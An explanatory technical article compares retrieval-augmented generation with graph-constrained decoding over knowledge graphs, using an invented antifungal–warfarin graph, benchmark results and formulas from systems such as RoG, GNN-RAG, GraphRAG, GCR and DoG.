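# Retrieval-augmented generation versus graph-constrained generation: a knowledge graph as evidence and as a limit on output

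## Language models, knowledge graphs and two ways to join them

Retrieval-augmented generation and graph-constrained generation are two ways of connecting a language model to a store of facts. A language model is a program that produces text. A knowledge graph is a database that holds facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant facts and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. In graph-constrained generation, software uses the graph to rule out some of the text that the model could otherwise produce. Engineers use both methods because language models produce false statements that read like true ones.

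### How a language model produces text, true or false

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. Software picks one (the likeliest, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The text that the user or the surrounding software supplies at the start is the prompt. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the tokens of an answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

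$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Retrieval changes $x$, while a constraint limits the values $y_i$ can take. Neither changes the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without being given a source. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They gave a model called BART the opening words "The Sun", with no documents, and it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*.

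That works for a famous novel and much less well for an obscure date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns. A companion post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, compares the problem to image recognition. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

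The paper makes this precise by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and label each one valid or not. Any language model can do the labelling: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

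$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{label}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{label}}$ is the share of statements it mislabels, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and the paper argues that it is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays the fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a date never appeared in the training text, labelling is close to random guessing, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{label}}$ approaches one half and the bound on the error rate approaches 1. A related result covers facts that appeared only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur a single time, the model should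 get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These results hold even if the training text contains no errors.

A model could avoid false answers by always answering "I don't know", and later training could in principle teach it to give that answer where its knowledge is limited. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Their analysis also covers models that search for information, and retrieval alone does not remove the incentive to guess when a search finds nothing.

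A correct fact in the prompt does not guarantee a correct answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier experiments on judging whether a conclusion follows from a given premise. Models may rely on whether the conclusion appeared in their training data rather than on the premise. Context adherence means following the supplied facts when they conflict with training, and any design that works through the prompt depends on it.

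### What a knowledge graph contains

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, which consists of an entity, a relation and a second entity, as in (fluconazole, treats, oral thrush). A path is a chain of triples in which each begins at an entity already reached. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a path in which Alice is married to Bob and Bob is the father of Charlie. They write that one could reason from this path that Alice is Charlie's mother. That is an inference from the two facts in the path, and it may be wrong, because Alice could also be Charlie's stepmother.

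Well-known general graphs include Wikidata, DBpedia and Freebase. They can be large. The part of Freebase that Luo and colleagues used holds about 2.6 million entities and 8.3 million triples, with some 7,000 kinds of relation. Specialist graphs can be far smaller. Luo and colleagues' medical graph has just under 10,000 entities and 15 kinds of relation.

Many graphs come with an ontology, a schema of the types and relations they allow. A medical ontology might specify that "treats" runs from a drug to a disease and that "interacts with" runs from a drug to a drug. Software can use these rules to reject (oral thrush, treats, warfarin) as malformed, but not to check whether a well-formed statement such as (nystatin, interacts with, warfarin) is true.

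A graph also needs a rule for facts it doesn't contain. The closed-world assumption treats a missing fact as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a railway timetable, because if no 10:15 train is listed, there isn't one. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that under open-world assumptions, an empty query result does not establish that something is false in reality. The open-world assumption is safer for medicine, because nobody has a complete list of drug interactions.

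### An example: three thrush drugs and warfarin

Suppose a small graph contains these four triples:

- (fluconazole, treats, oral thrush)
- (miconazole, treats, oral thrush)
- (nystatin, treats, oral thrush)
- (fluconazole, interacts with, warfarin)

The drug warfarin slows blood clotting. The question is which of the three thrush drugs interact with it. The correct answer is fluconazole and miconazole, but the graph lacks the triple (miconazole, interacts with, warfarin).

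The graph is invented, but the pharmacology is real. HSE's *Fungal Infections (Dental)* (2026), a guideline from Ireland's health service, lists all three drugs as treatments. It warns that fluconazole enhances the effect of warfarin, and its entry for miconazole gel reads "Do not prescribe for patients taking warfarin." MHRA's *Miconazole (Daktarin)*, a September 2017 notice from Britain's medicines regulator, explains that miconazole inhibits several liver enzymes, including CYP2C9, which can heighten warfarin's effect and lead to bleeding. By then the regulator had received 175 reports of possible interactions between the two drugs, three of them fatal.

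*Antimycotic treatment of oral candidiasis in warfarin users* (2020) estimated the size of the effect from prescriptions and blood tests. It tracked the international normalised ratio (INR), which rises as blood takes longer to clot. Mean INR rose by 0.83 after patients on warfarin started fluconazole and by 1.27 after they started miconazole gel. The share of patients with an INR above 5 rose from 4.3% to 15.3% with fluconazole and from 5.5% to 30.1% with miconazole. With nystatin, the mean change was 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On these figures, the miconazole interaction, which is missing from the example graph, is more dangerous than the fluconazole one.

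The gap is also plausible. The MHRA began its review after a coroner, reporting on a patient's death from a brain haemorrhage, suggested that health professionals might be unaware of the interaction. Case reports had been in the medical literature since the 1980s.

In the graph, miconazole and nystatin look the same because each treats thrush and neither has a link to warfarin. Under a closed-world reading, neither drug interacts with warfarin, which is correct for nystatin but dangerously wrong for miconazole. An open-world reading leaves both cases undecided. Even the official product information for a nystatin suspension, on the British medicines site emc, lists "None known" under interactions, which is slightly weaker than "none" because it describes only the evidence so far.

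### The two designs

In graph-guided retrieval, software matches the question to entities in the graph, selects some of the triples around them (the retrieved subgraph), adds these to the prompt as text and lets the model answer as usual. For the warfarin question, the prompt might contain all four triples followed by the question. The model can still generate any token at every step. It may answer "fluconazole", the only answer the triples support. It may also add miconazole from parametric knowledge, which would be correct, or nystatin, which would be wrong.

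In graph-constrained generation, software intervenes while the model is producing its output. Before each token, it sets to zero the probability of any token that would leave the set of outputs the graph allows. In the system of Luo and colleagues the allowed outputs are paths in the graph. The model can therefore produce the path from fluconazole to warfarin, but it can't produce one from miconazole to warfarin, however probable its training made that path. It can't produce the one from nystatin either. The rule blocks a true statement and a false one on the same ground, namely that the graph contains neither. (The limit in this system covers the path only; the model then writes an answer without it.)

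"Graph-constrained generation" is a convenient general label, but papers more often use "graph-constrained reasoning", which is Luo and colleagues' name for their whole system, or "graph-constrained decoding", their name for the step that restricts the tokens. Decoding means turning the model's probabilities into text. "Retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG, also covers systems that don't use graphs. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Approaches and Functionalities in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allow the external source to be a collection of documents, a knowledge graph or a vector store, which is a database that finds text by numerical similarity.

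Both lines of work go back to 2020, and the two founding papers share two authors, Fabio Petroni and Sebastian Riedel. Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in May of that year, using Wikipedia passages as the source, not a knowledge graph. Their system correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in the Natural Questions test, against 34.5% for T5-11B, a much larger model without retrieval. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, it was still right 11.8% of the time, whereas a system that only copies answers from passages would score zero. Some of those correct answers may have come from partial clues in the passages and others from parametric knowledge. The retrieved text informed the output but did not limit it.

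The other paper, *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020), appeared in October. It introduced GENRE, a model that names the Wikipedia article a piece of text refers to. GENRE generates the title token by token, and without a restriction it sometimes produced titles that don't exist. De Cao and colleagues therefore stored the valid titles in a trie, a tree of token prefixes, and allowed only continuations found in it. The average score on six test sets was 88.8 out of 100 with the constraint and 79.6 without it. The constraint applied to names rather than facts, and Luo and colleagues later extended the idea to whole paths. Because GENRE uses constrained generation to do retrieval, the two approaches are not entirely separate.

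### The usual test questions and how papers score them

Much of the evidence on both designs comes from two sets of questions that Freebase can answer. WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) has 1,628 test questions, and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), the harder set, has 3,531. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the question is where the American footballer JaMarcus Russell is from, and the graph answers it with a single triple linking him to Mobile, his place of birth. About half of the WebQSP questions have several correct answers, and 12% have ten or more.

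That is why papers usually report two measures. Hit is the share of questions for which at least one correct answer appears in the output. F1 also takes account of wrong and missing answers. It combines precision (the share of the given answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that were given):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

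Applied to the warfarin question, the two measures come out like this:

| Answer given | Hit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluconazole and miconazole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fluconazole only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| All three drugs | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

An answer that leaves out miconazole gets full marks on Hit. F1 penalises it more heavily than the answer that wrongly includes nystatin. That suits this case, but only by coincidence, since neither measure takes harm into account. Both give zero for declining to answer, as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

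The gap between the measures is large. With ChatGPT producing the final answers, Luo and colleagues' constrained system reached a Hit of 92.6 and an F1 of 73.2 on WebQSP, and a Hit of 72.7 and an F1 of 60.9 on CWQ. ChatGPT alone, with no graph, had a Hit of 59.3 on WebQSP. These models date from 2022 to 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Because parametric knowledge is enough to answer so many of the questions, a correct answer is weak evidence that a system used the graph. Such tests also use questions chosen to be answerable from Freebase, so high scores give little reassurance about a case like miconazole, where the graph lacks the relevant fact.

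## Using a graph to choose what the model reads

When Freebase holds the answer to a question, a system still has to find it among millions of triples and add it to the model's input. Graph-guided retrieval does this in four steps: linking, selection, conversion into input and generation.

### The four steps

Linking means matching names in the question to entities in the graph. This is easy in the example graph, which has one entity for warfarin and one for oral thrush, but harder in large graphs. *GNN-RAG* (Mavromatis and Karypis, 2024) shows a question about Erin Brockovich as a film character for which a rival system retrieved facts about her as a person. Many tests skip linking. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), for instance, uses questions whose entities are already linked to the graph, so its scores don't reflect linking errors.

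The crudest way to select a subgraph is to take every triple within a fixed number of hops, where one hop is one triple. In the example graph, one hop from warfarin reaches only (fluconazole, interacts with, warfarin). Miconazole first appears at the third hop, through fluconazole and oral thrush. A search that starts from both warfarin and oral thrush finds all four triples in one hop. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs with Graph Foundation Models*, write that a small subgraph may miss a path the answer depends on, while a large one buries the path in redundant facts. A fixed hop limit also doesn't adjust to the difficulty of the question.

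Systems usually give the model the subgraph as text, either as triples with arrows between the parts or as ordinary sentences. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the second option with the triple (Marcel Grossmann, introduced Riemannian geometry to, Albert Einstein). Their rewritten sentence also says that Einstein applied this geometry in general relativity and learned of it while the two men were collaborating. Those details aren't in the triple, so they came either from other triples or from the rewriting. A few systems also use vectors. In G-Retriever, which Liu and colleagues review, a neural network encodes the subgraph as a list of numbers that goes into the model alongside the text. Scores on WebQSP fell when the researchers removed the text or replaced the encoded graph with numbers that carried no graph structure.

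The last step is ordinary generation, with a longer prompt.

### Why the graph enters only as a condition

Write $q$ for the question and $S$ for the retrieved subgraph. The probability of an answer $y$ is then

$$p(y \mid q, S) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid q, S, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This is the formula for any prompt, with $q$ and $S$ in place of $x$. The subgraph appears only to the right of the bar, as something the probabilities depend on. Yuan and colleagues write this as a function call: the language model takes the question, the subgraph and some supporting documents, and returns an answer.

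What $S$ cannot do is rule anything out. A language model gives each token $t$ a score $s_t$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}$$

Since $e^{s_t}$ is positive for any finite score, every token keeps some probability whatever the prompt contains. (Software often discards the least likely tokens before drawing one, but it discards them for being unlikely, not for being absent from the graph.)

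The invented probabilities below show how likely the model is to name each drug first when answering the warfarin question, before and after it reads the four triples.

| First drug named | Before retrieval | After retrieval | Interacts with warfarin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluconazole | 0.50 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Miconazole | 0.30 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Nystatin | 0.20 | 0.05 | No known interaction |

The chance of starting with a false answer falls from 20% to 5%, but the chance of starting with miconazole, a true answer, also falls, from 30% to 10%. Nothing in the triples counts against miconazole. It loses probability because fluconazole gains it and the three probabilities must add up to 1. After retrieval, miconazole is still more likely than nystatin, by two to one. That difference can only come from the model's parametric knowledge, because the graph doesn't distinguish between the two drugs.

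How much of this a user sees depends on how the software chooses tokens. If it always takes the most likely token, every answer begins with fluconazole. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, about one answer in ten begins with miconazole and one in twenty with nystatin.

So far $S$ has been given, but a system also has to pick it. In their paper on graph-constrained reasoning, Luo and colleagues give a general formula for answering from graph paths. With subgraphs in place of paths, and $G$ for the whole graph, it reads

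$$p(a \mid q, G) = \sum_{S} p(a \mid q, S)\; p(S \mid q, G)$$

The first factor is the probability of the answer $a$ once the model has read a particular subgraph, and the second is the probability of retrieving that subgraph. A wrong answer can come from either. Most research on graph-guided retrieval is about the second factor.

### What the graph does in five systems

Five well-known systems use the graph in quite different ways.

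| System | Where the graph comes from | What the graph does | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | Existing graph | Supplies entities that fit a planned chain of relations | Paths |
| GNN-RAG | Existing graph | Carries signals between neighbours to score possible answers | Shortest paths to the best candidates |
| HippoRAG | Triples extracted from documents | Spreads a score outwards from the question's entities | The top-ranked passages |
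| Think-on-Graph | Existing graph | Offers the next links to follow | The links explored so far |
| GraphRAG | Entities and relations extracted from documents | Sorts entities into groups | Reports on the groups |

RoG is the system in *Reasoning on Graphs*. It begins with a plan, which is a chain of relations with no entities in it. For the question "Who is the child of Alice?" the plan might be "married to, then father of". Software starts at Alice and follows those relations through the graph to Bob and then Charlie, and the model reads the resulting path. Luo and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to write the plans and to answer from the paths, using the three likeliest plans for each question. With $z$ for a plan, their formula is

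$$p(a \mid q, G) = \sum_{z} p(a \mid q, z, G)\; p(z \mid q)$$

The last factor does not include the graph. The model writes its plan from what it learned about Freebase's relations in training, so it can plan a step that Freebase doesn't have. Relations change less often than entities do, which is one advantage of planning in them. The same plan still works after Alice remarries, provided someone updates the triple.

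GNN-RAG gives the search to a graph neural network, which represents each entity as a vector and updates the vectors in rounds. In round $l$, the vector $h_v$ for entity $v$ becomes

$$h_v^{(l)} = \psi\Big(h_v^{(l-1)}, \sum_{v' \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \omega(q, r)\, m_{vv'}^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $m_{vv'}$ is the signal from neighbour $v'$, and $\omega(q,r)$ measures how relevant the relation $r$ between them is to the question. The function $\psi$ combines the old vector with the incoming signals. After three rounds, an entity's vector can reflect facts three hops away. Then, before the language model reads anything, the network scores every entity as a possible answer, and software writes out the shortest paths from the question's entities to the best candidates.

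HippoRAG is named after the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and its method resembles what psychologists call spreading activation. In a simplified version on the example graph, warfarin and oral thrush each start with half the score and divide it equally among their neighbours. Warfarin's only neighbour, fluconazole, receives 1/2. Oral thrush gives 1/6 each to fluconazole, miconazole and nystatin, so fluconazole ends the round with 2/3. The full algorithm, personalised PageRank, also returns part of the score to the starting entities each round and repeats until the scores settle. HippoRAG uses these scores to rank passages of text, so the model reads passages rather than triples.

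Liu and colleagues report mixed results for HippoRAG. On two of three test sets, it found all the passages needed for an answer more often than ColBERTv2, a text retriever that doesn't use a graph. On a later test, it scored below plain retrieval with Qwen3-Emb-8B, a newer model that finds text by similarity. The later result fits a more general point that Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) make in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, that a graph has to supply information that text similarity can't, and every new similarity model makes that harder.

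In Think-on-Graph, the language model explores the graph without a separate retriever. At each step, it chooses which relations and entities to follow and decides whether it has enough to answer. This takes more computation, because every step needs further calls to the model. *FiDeLiS* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) cut the running time by a factor of about 1.7 by narrowing the choices before passing them to the model. Think-on-Graph also has a depth limit, and Liu and colleagues note that when the search reaches it, the system can fall back on parametric knowledge. A search from miconazole would find no link to warfarin, and the model might then answer, correctly, that the two interact. A user would need to know that no path in the graph supported this answer.

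*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) presents GraphRAG, a system built at Microsoft for questions that no single passage or path can answer, such as what the main themes of a document collection are. A language model reads the documents in chunks and lists the entities and relationships in each. An algorithm divides the resulting graph into communities, groups of closely linked entities nested inside larger groups, and the model writes a report on each. To answer a question, the model drafts partial answers from batches of reports and rates each draft's helpfulness from 0 to 100. Software discards the drafts rated 0 and puts the highest-rated ones into a final prompt for the model.

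The graph in this case is itself the output of a language model, and its errors can become evidence. An example in Edge and colleagues shows how easily this happens. Their sample text reports that Quantum Systems acquired a chipmaker, NeoChip, in 2016 and that NeoChip has just listed on a stock exchange. The extracted relationship is that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until the listing. The text doesn't mention the end of that ownership, and a parent company can keep most of the shares after a listing. (A false sentence that someone has planted in the documents could enter the graph by the same route.)

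### Did GraphRAG need the graph?

Questions about themes have no reference answers, so Edge and colleagues could not score GraphRAG with Hit or F1. They used one language model to generate users, tasks and questions for each collection, and a second to compare pairs of answers. On collections of around a million tokens, the second model rated GraphRAG's answers as more comprehensive and more diverse than answers from ordinary retrieval by text similarity.

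The comparison that matters for the graph is with a system that summarises the source documents directly, with no entities or communities, and combines those summaries in the same way. Liu and colleagues point out that these graph-free summaries also beat ordinary retrieval. Whether the community reports added anything beyond that depended on the size of the communities and on how the researchers ran the evaluation. When they counted the factual claims in the answers instead of relying on the judge's preferences, they found no significant difference between the reports and the graph-free summaries. Much of GraphRAG's advantage therefore seems to come from reading the whole collection in advance, and these results don't show that a graph is a better way to organise that reading than the alternatives.

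### What retrieval does well

Because the graph doesn't restrict the output, the model can write whatever the question requires, including things that a path through a graph can't express. For example, it can explain why fluconazole affects warfarin, compare the three drugs, or warn that the supplied list may be incomplete.

Adding facts is also easy. Putting (miconazole, interacts with, warfarin) in the example graph adds the missing interaction to the next prompt without retraining the model. Removing facts can be harder. Liu and colleagues note that LightRAG, another system that builds its graph from text, has a method for adding new material, but that replacing or deleting old material needs separate rules. GraphRAG has a similar difficulty. Its reports on large communities draw on reports on the smaller communities within them, so correcting one document means updating several layers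 of summaries.

Retrieval works with almost any language model, including commercial ones that outsiders can reach only through a prompt. Luo and colleagues took the paths that RoG retrieved and gave them to models that had not been specially trained to read them. ChatGPT's first answer was correct on 66.8% of WebQSP questions without the paths and on 81.5% with them. On the harder CWQ questions, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 52.7%. On WebQSP, the largest gain was for Flan-T5-XL, a much weaker model, which rose from 31.0% to 67.9%.

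### When the facts don't arrive

In terms of coverage, the probability that the retrieved subgraph contains the facts needed for a correct answer, the accuracy of the whole system is

$$\text{accuracy} = c\,r + (1 - c)\,g$$

where $c$ is coverage, $r$ is the model's accuracy when the facts are there, and $g$ is its accuracy when they aren't. Suppose $c = 0.8$, $r = 0.9$ and $g = 0.2$. Accuracy is then 0.76, and even a model that never misread anything would reach only 0.84.

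Mavromatis and Karypis measured how often a retriever found at least one correct answer on WebQSP, which is close to measuring coverage. They also counted the median number of tokens in the retrieved paths.

| Retriever | One-hop questions: answer found | Tokens | Two-hop questions: answer found | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 87.1% | 150 | 82.1% | 435 |
| Graph neural network, one round | 83.6% | 112 | 79.8% | 2,582 |
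| Graph neural network, three rounds | 82.4% | 105 | 88.5% | 357 |

The best retriever in each column still missed every correct answer on more than a tenth of the questions. RoG did better on one-hop questions, where the main task is to understand the wording, and the three-round network did better on questions that needed more hops. Like Hit, this measure requires only one correct answer per question.

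Sui and colleagues used a stricter measure on CWQ, the share of necessary steps that a retriever found. Their method found 72.6% of the steps at the first hop and 62.8% at depths beyond three. A simple retriever that matched triples to the question by similarity fell from 59.3% to 47.3%. Distant facts often share no words with the question, so they are hard to find by similarity alone.

Retrieving more is an obvious remedy, and it works up to a point. When Mavromatis and Karypis combined their network's paths with RoG's, F1 on WebQSP rose from 71.3 to 73.5. Adding paths from a second network lowered it to 72.3, and they suggest that the longer input confused the model. The effect also depends on which model reads the paths. On CWQ, the combined paths raised ChatGPT's Hit from 64.1 to 65.4 but lowered Flan-T5-XL's from 51.0 to 41.5.

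Irrelevant facts can even be worse than none. In one test of RoG, Luo and colleagues replaced the planned paths with random ones, and F1 on WebQSP fell to 35.2, against 49.7 with no paths. On CWQ, however, random paths did slightly better than no paths, at 37.6 against 33.8, although the paper presents the WebQSP finding as a general result.

A system can also retrieve the right entity but lose the facts that connect it to the question. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with GNN-RAG on CWQ in which thinning out the subgraph before the search made the graph neural network better at picking the correct entities but made the language model's final answers worse. The thinning had removed triples that linked those entities to the question, so the software had no path to extract. In the family example, this is like keeping Charlie as the top candidate but deleting Bob, who links Charlie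 to Alice.

The layout of the facts also matters. Yuan and colleagues argue that a flat list of triples leaves the model to reconstruct the chain of reasoning. An experiment in Liu and colleagues' review supports this argument, as two GPT models scored lower on CWQ when researchers replaced a system's paths with shuffled triples. The shuffling changed both the grouping and the order of the triples, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change affected the scores.

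### When the model misreads or ignores them

Another RoG test shows how many correct answers a model can lose between reading and answering. If RoG returned every answer on its retrieved paths, it would find 67.9% of the correct answers on CWQ, but only 18.9% of what it returned would be correct. After the model read the paths and chose among them, precision rose to 57.7% and recall fell to 58.2%. This improved F1 from 22.3 to 56.2, but the model left out correct answers that were in its prompt. For a question about drug interactions, leaving out a correct answer is more worrying than including a wrong one, because a reader has no way to notice an omission.

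Sui and colleagues give a clear example of a system misreading the paths it retrieved. Asked for the form of government of the country that uses the Iranian rial, Think-on-Graph retrieved three paths. Each ran from the currency to Iran, then to "Islamic republic", "theocracy" or "unitary state", and then back to Iran. All three forms of government were correct, but the system answered "Iran", the last entity on each path.

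However, an answer can disagree with the graph and still be correct. Luo and colleagues asked for the home stadium of the team that won baseball's World Series in 1946. Without the graph, ChatGPT answered Sportsman's Park, which they class as a hallucination because the reference answer is Busch Stadium. But the winners, the St. Louis Cardinals, did play at Sportsman's Park in 1946. ChatGPT answered for that season, while the graph listed the team's present stadium.

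### The 33% figure for RoG

In their paper on graph-constrained reasoning, Luo and colleagues justify the approach partly by stating that RoG "still experiences 33% hallucination errors". The figure comes from *FiDeLiS*, where it has a narrower meaning. Sui and colleagues checked each reasoning step that RoG generated for WebQSP against the graph and found that 67% were valid. The other 33% either had a formatting error or did not exist in the graph.

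So the figure refers to steps, not answers. The same paper reported that RoG's first answer was correct on 83% of WebQSP questions, which would be impossible if a third of its answers were false. A badly formatted step also isn't a false statement, and under the open-world assumption a step missing from Freebase might still be true.

RoG's design suggests another reason to be cautious about the 33% figure. Sui and colleagues describe their check as an analysis of "reasoning path generation", which probably refers to the plans. If so, an invalid step does little direct harm, because software that tries to follow the plan through the graph finds no match and returns nothing. Retrieval loses coverage, but the model never receives a false path. The 33% is good evidence that a model writes unreliable plans when nothing restricts it to the graph's relations, but it doesn't measure how often RoG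 misleads its users.

These results also don't show how often a current model adds unsupported statements to good evidence. The models tested are too old, and Hit and F1 only compare short answers with a reference list. Measuring that rate requires checking every sentence of an answer against the supplied text. To measure context adherence, researchers must give the model altered facts, which some do by changing the graph.

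## Using a graph to limit what the model can write

Graph-constrained generation sets the score of any token that would take the output outside the graph to minus infinity. The softmax function then gives that token a probability of exactly zero, whereas any finite score would leave it some probability.

### The mask at one token

Let $A$ be the set of tokens allowed next. The mask leaves their scores alone and replaces every other score with $-\infty$. The softmax then gives

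$$\tilde{p}_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{v \in A} e^{s_v}} & \text{if } t \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model has written "miconazole →" and the next token must begin a relation. The model gives "interacts" a probability of 0.9 and "treats" 0.1, based on its parametric knowledge. The example graph has no interaction for miconazole, so the mask sets "interacts" to 0. Renormalisation then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so "treats" rises from 0.1 to 1.

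The mask preserves the odds between any two allowed tokens. If the only two allowed tokens have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 before the mask, they have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 after it. But the odds between two whole outputs can change a great deal.

### Looking up the allowed tokens in a trie

The set $A$ depends on everything the model has written since the path began, and a trie is a quick way to look it up. To build a trie for the warfarin question, suppose the question names the three thrush drugs and the search starts from them. Following each triple from its first entity to its second gives four paths, one per triple. No path is longer than one triple, because no triple begins with oral thrush or warfarin.

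For the same reason, a search starting from warfarin would find nothing unless the graph also contained the reverse triple, (warfarin, interacts with, fluconazole). Freebase stores many relations in both directions. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the question is who Niall Ferguson's wife is, and the path runs from Ferguson to his son Thomas through "children", then from Thomas to Ayaan Hirsi Ali through "parents".

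The trie stores tokens, not words. Suppose the model's tokeniser splits fluconazole into "flu" and "conazole", miconazole into "mi" and "conazole", nystatin into "ny" and "statin", and warfarin into "war" and "farin". The path from fluconazole to warfarin then takes nine steps:

| Written so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | flu, mi, ny |
| flu | conazole |
| fluconazole | → |
| fluconazole → | treats, interacts |
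| fluconazole → interacts | with |
| fluconazole → interacts with | → |
| fluconazole → interacts with → | war |
| fluconazole → interacts with → war | farin |
| fluconazole → interacts with → warfarin | (end of path) |

The model can choose between tokens at only two of the nine steps. At the other seven, the trie allows only one token, which gets a probability of 1 regardless of the model's scores.

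The tokens allowed after "conazole" depend on the token before it. After "flu" and "conazole", the path can continue with either relation, but after "mi" and "conazole" it can only continue with "treats". Even a model that assigns a high probability to the miconazole interaction will, once it has written "mi", finish by writing that miconazole treats oral thrush, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

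### Graph-constrained reasoning, step by step

In graph-constrained reasoning (GCR), a system by Luo and colleagues, software first identifies the entities named in the question and collects every path of up to two hops that starts from them. It then writes each path as a line of text, with arrows between entities and relations and a marker at each end.

Next, it splits these lines into tokens and stores them in a trie. The first two steps are a form of retrieval, but the retrieved paths go into the mask instead of the prompt. The two-hop limit therefore has a stronger effect here. The model can't write a path to a fact three hops away, whereas in graph-guided retrieval that fact would only be missing from the prompt.

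In the third step, a small language model reads the question and the names of its entities, and generates ten paths under the mask. It uses beam search, which extends several partial outputs at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones at each step. In the main experiments, the model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that Luo and colleagues had trained on about 210,000 examples, each with a question, an answer and a shortest path between them in Freebase. The training matters because the mask ensures that a path is valid, but not that it is relevant to the question. Hit on WebQSP was 93 with both the mask and the training, and 28 with the mask alone.

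When a path reaches its closing marker, the software removes the mask. In the fourth step, the small model writes a proposed answer based on that path, and it can use any token.

Finally, a general model such as ChatGPT reads all ten paths with their proposed answers and writes the final answer, also without a mask. This step is ordinary graph-guided retrieval, with the small model as the retriever.

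Luo and colleagues express the mask as a function that is always 0 or 1. If $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of collected paths and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the tokens of a path, then

$$C(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_1 \dots w_i \text{ is the beginning of some path in } \mathcal{W} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The probability of a path $w$ together with a proposed answer $a$ is

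$$P(a, w \mid q) = P(a \mid q, w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid q, w_{1:i-1})\, C(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1})$$

A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so one disallowed token excludes a path. The factor for the answer, $P(a \mid q, w)$, does not include $C$.

### A limit that grows as the model writes

GCR fixes its set of paths before the model writes anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding on Graphs*, describe a system called DoG in which the allowed set grows. It begins with every triple that contains an entity from the question. Each time the model completes a triple $(e_i, r_i, e_i')$, the software adds all the triples that share an entity with it:

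$$\mathcal{G}_q \leftarrow \mathcal{G}_q \cup \{(e, r, e') \in \mathcal{G} : \{e, e'\} \cap \{e_i, e_i'\} \neq \emptyset\}$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the whole graph and $\mathcal{G}_q$ is the part the model may currently use. Suppose warfarin is the only entity the software has recognised in the question. At first, the model can write only one triple, (fluconazole, interacts with, warfarin). After writing it, the model can also write (fluconazole, treats, oral thrush). If it chooses that one, the triples for the other two drugs become available, so all four triples are now allowed.

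A new triple in DoG can connect to the earlier ones at either end, so the chain is less restricted than a path in GCR. DoG can therefore start from warfarin in this graph, but GCR can't.

The mask in DoG also switches on and off. After each triple, the software lifts the mask and the model comments in ordinary text, for instance on what the triple implies. The mask returns when the model generates a marker that opens another triple. The model writes its final answer without the mask. Between triples, it could therefore write that miconazole interacts with warfarin, although it could never write this as a triple.

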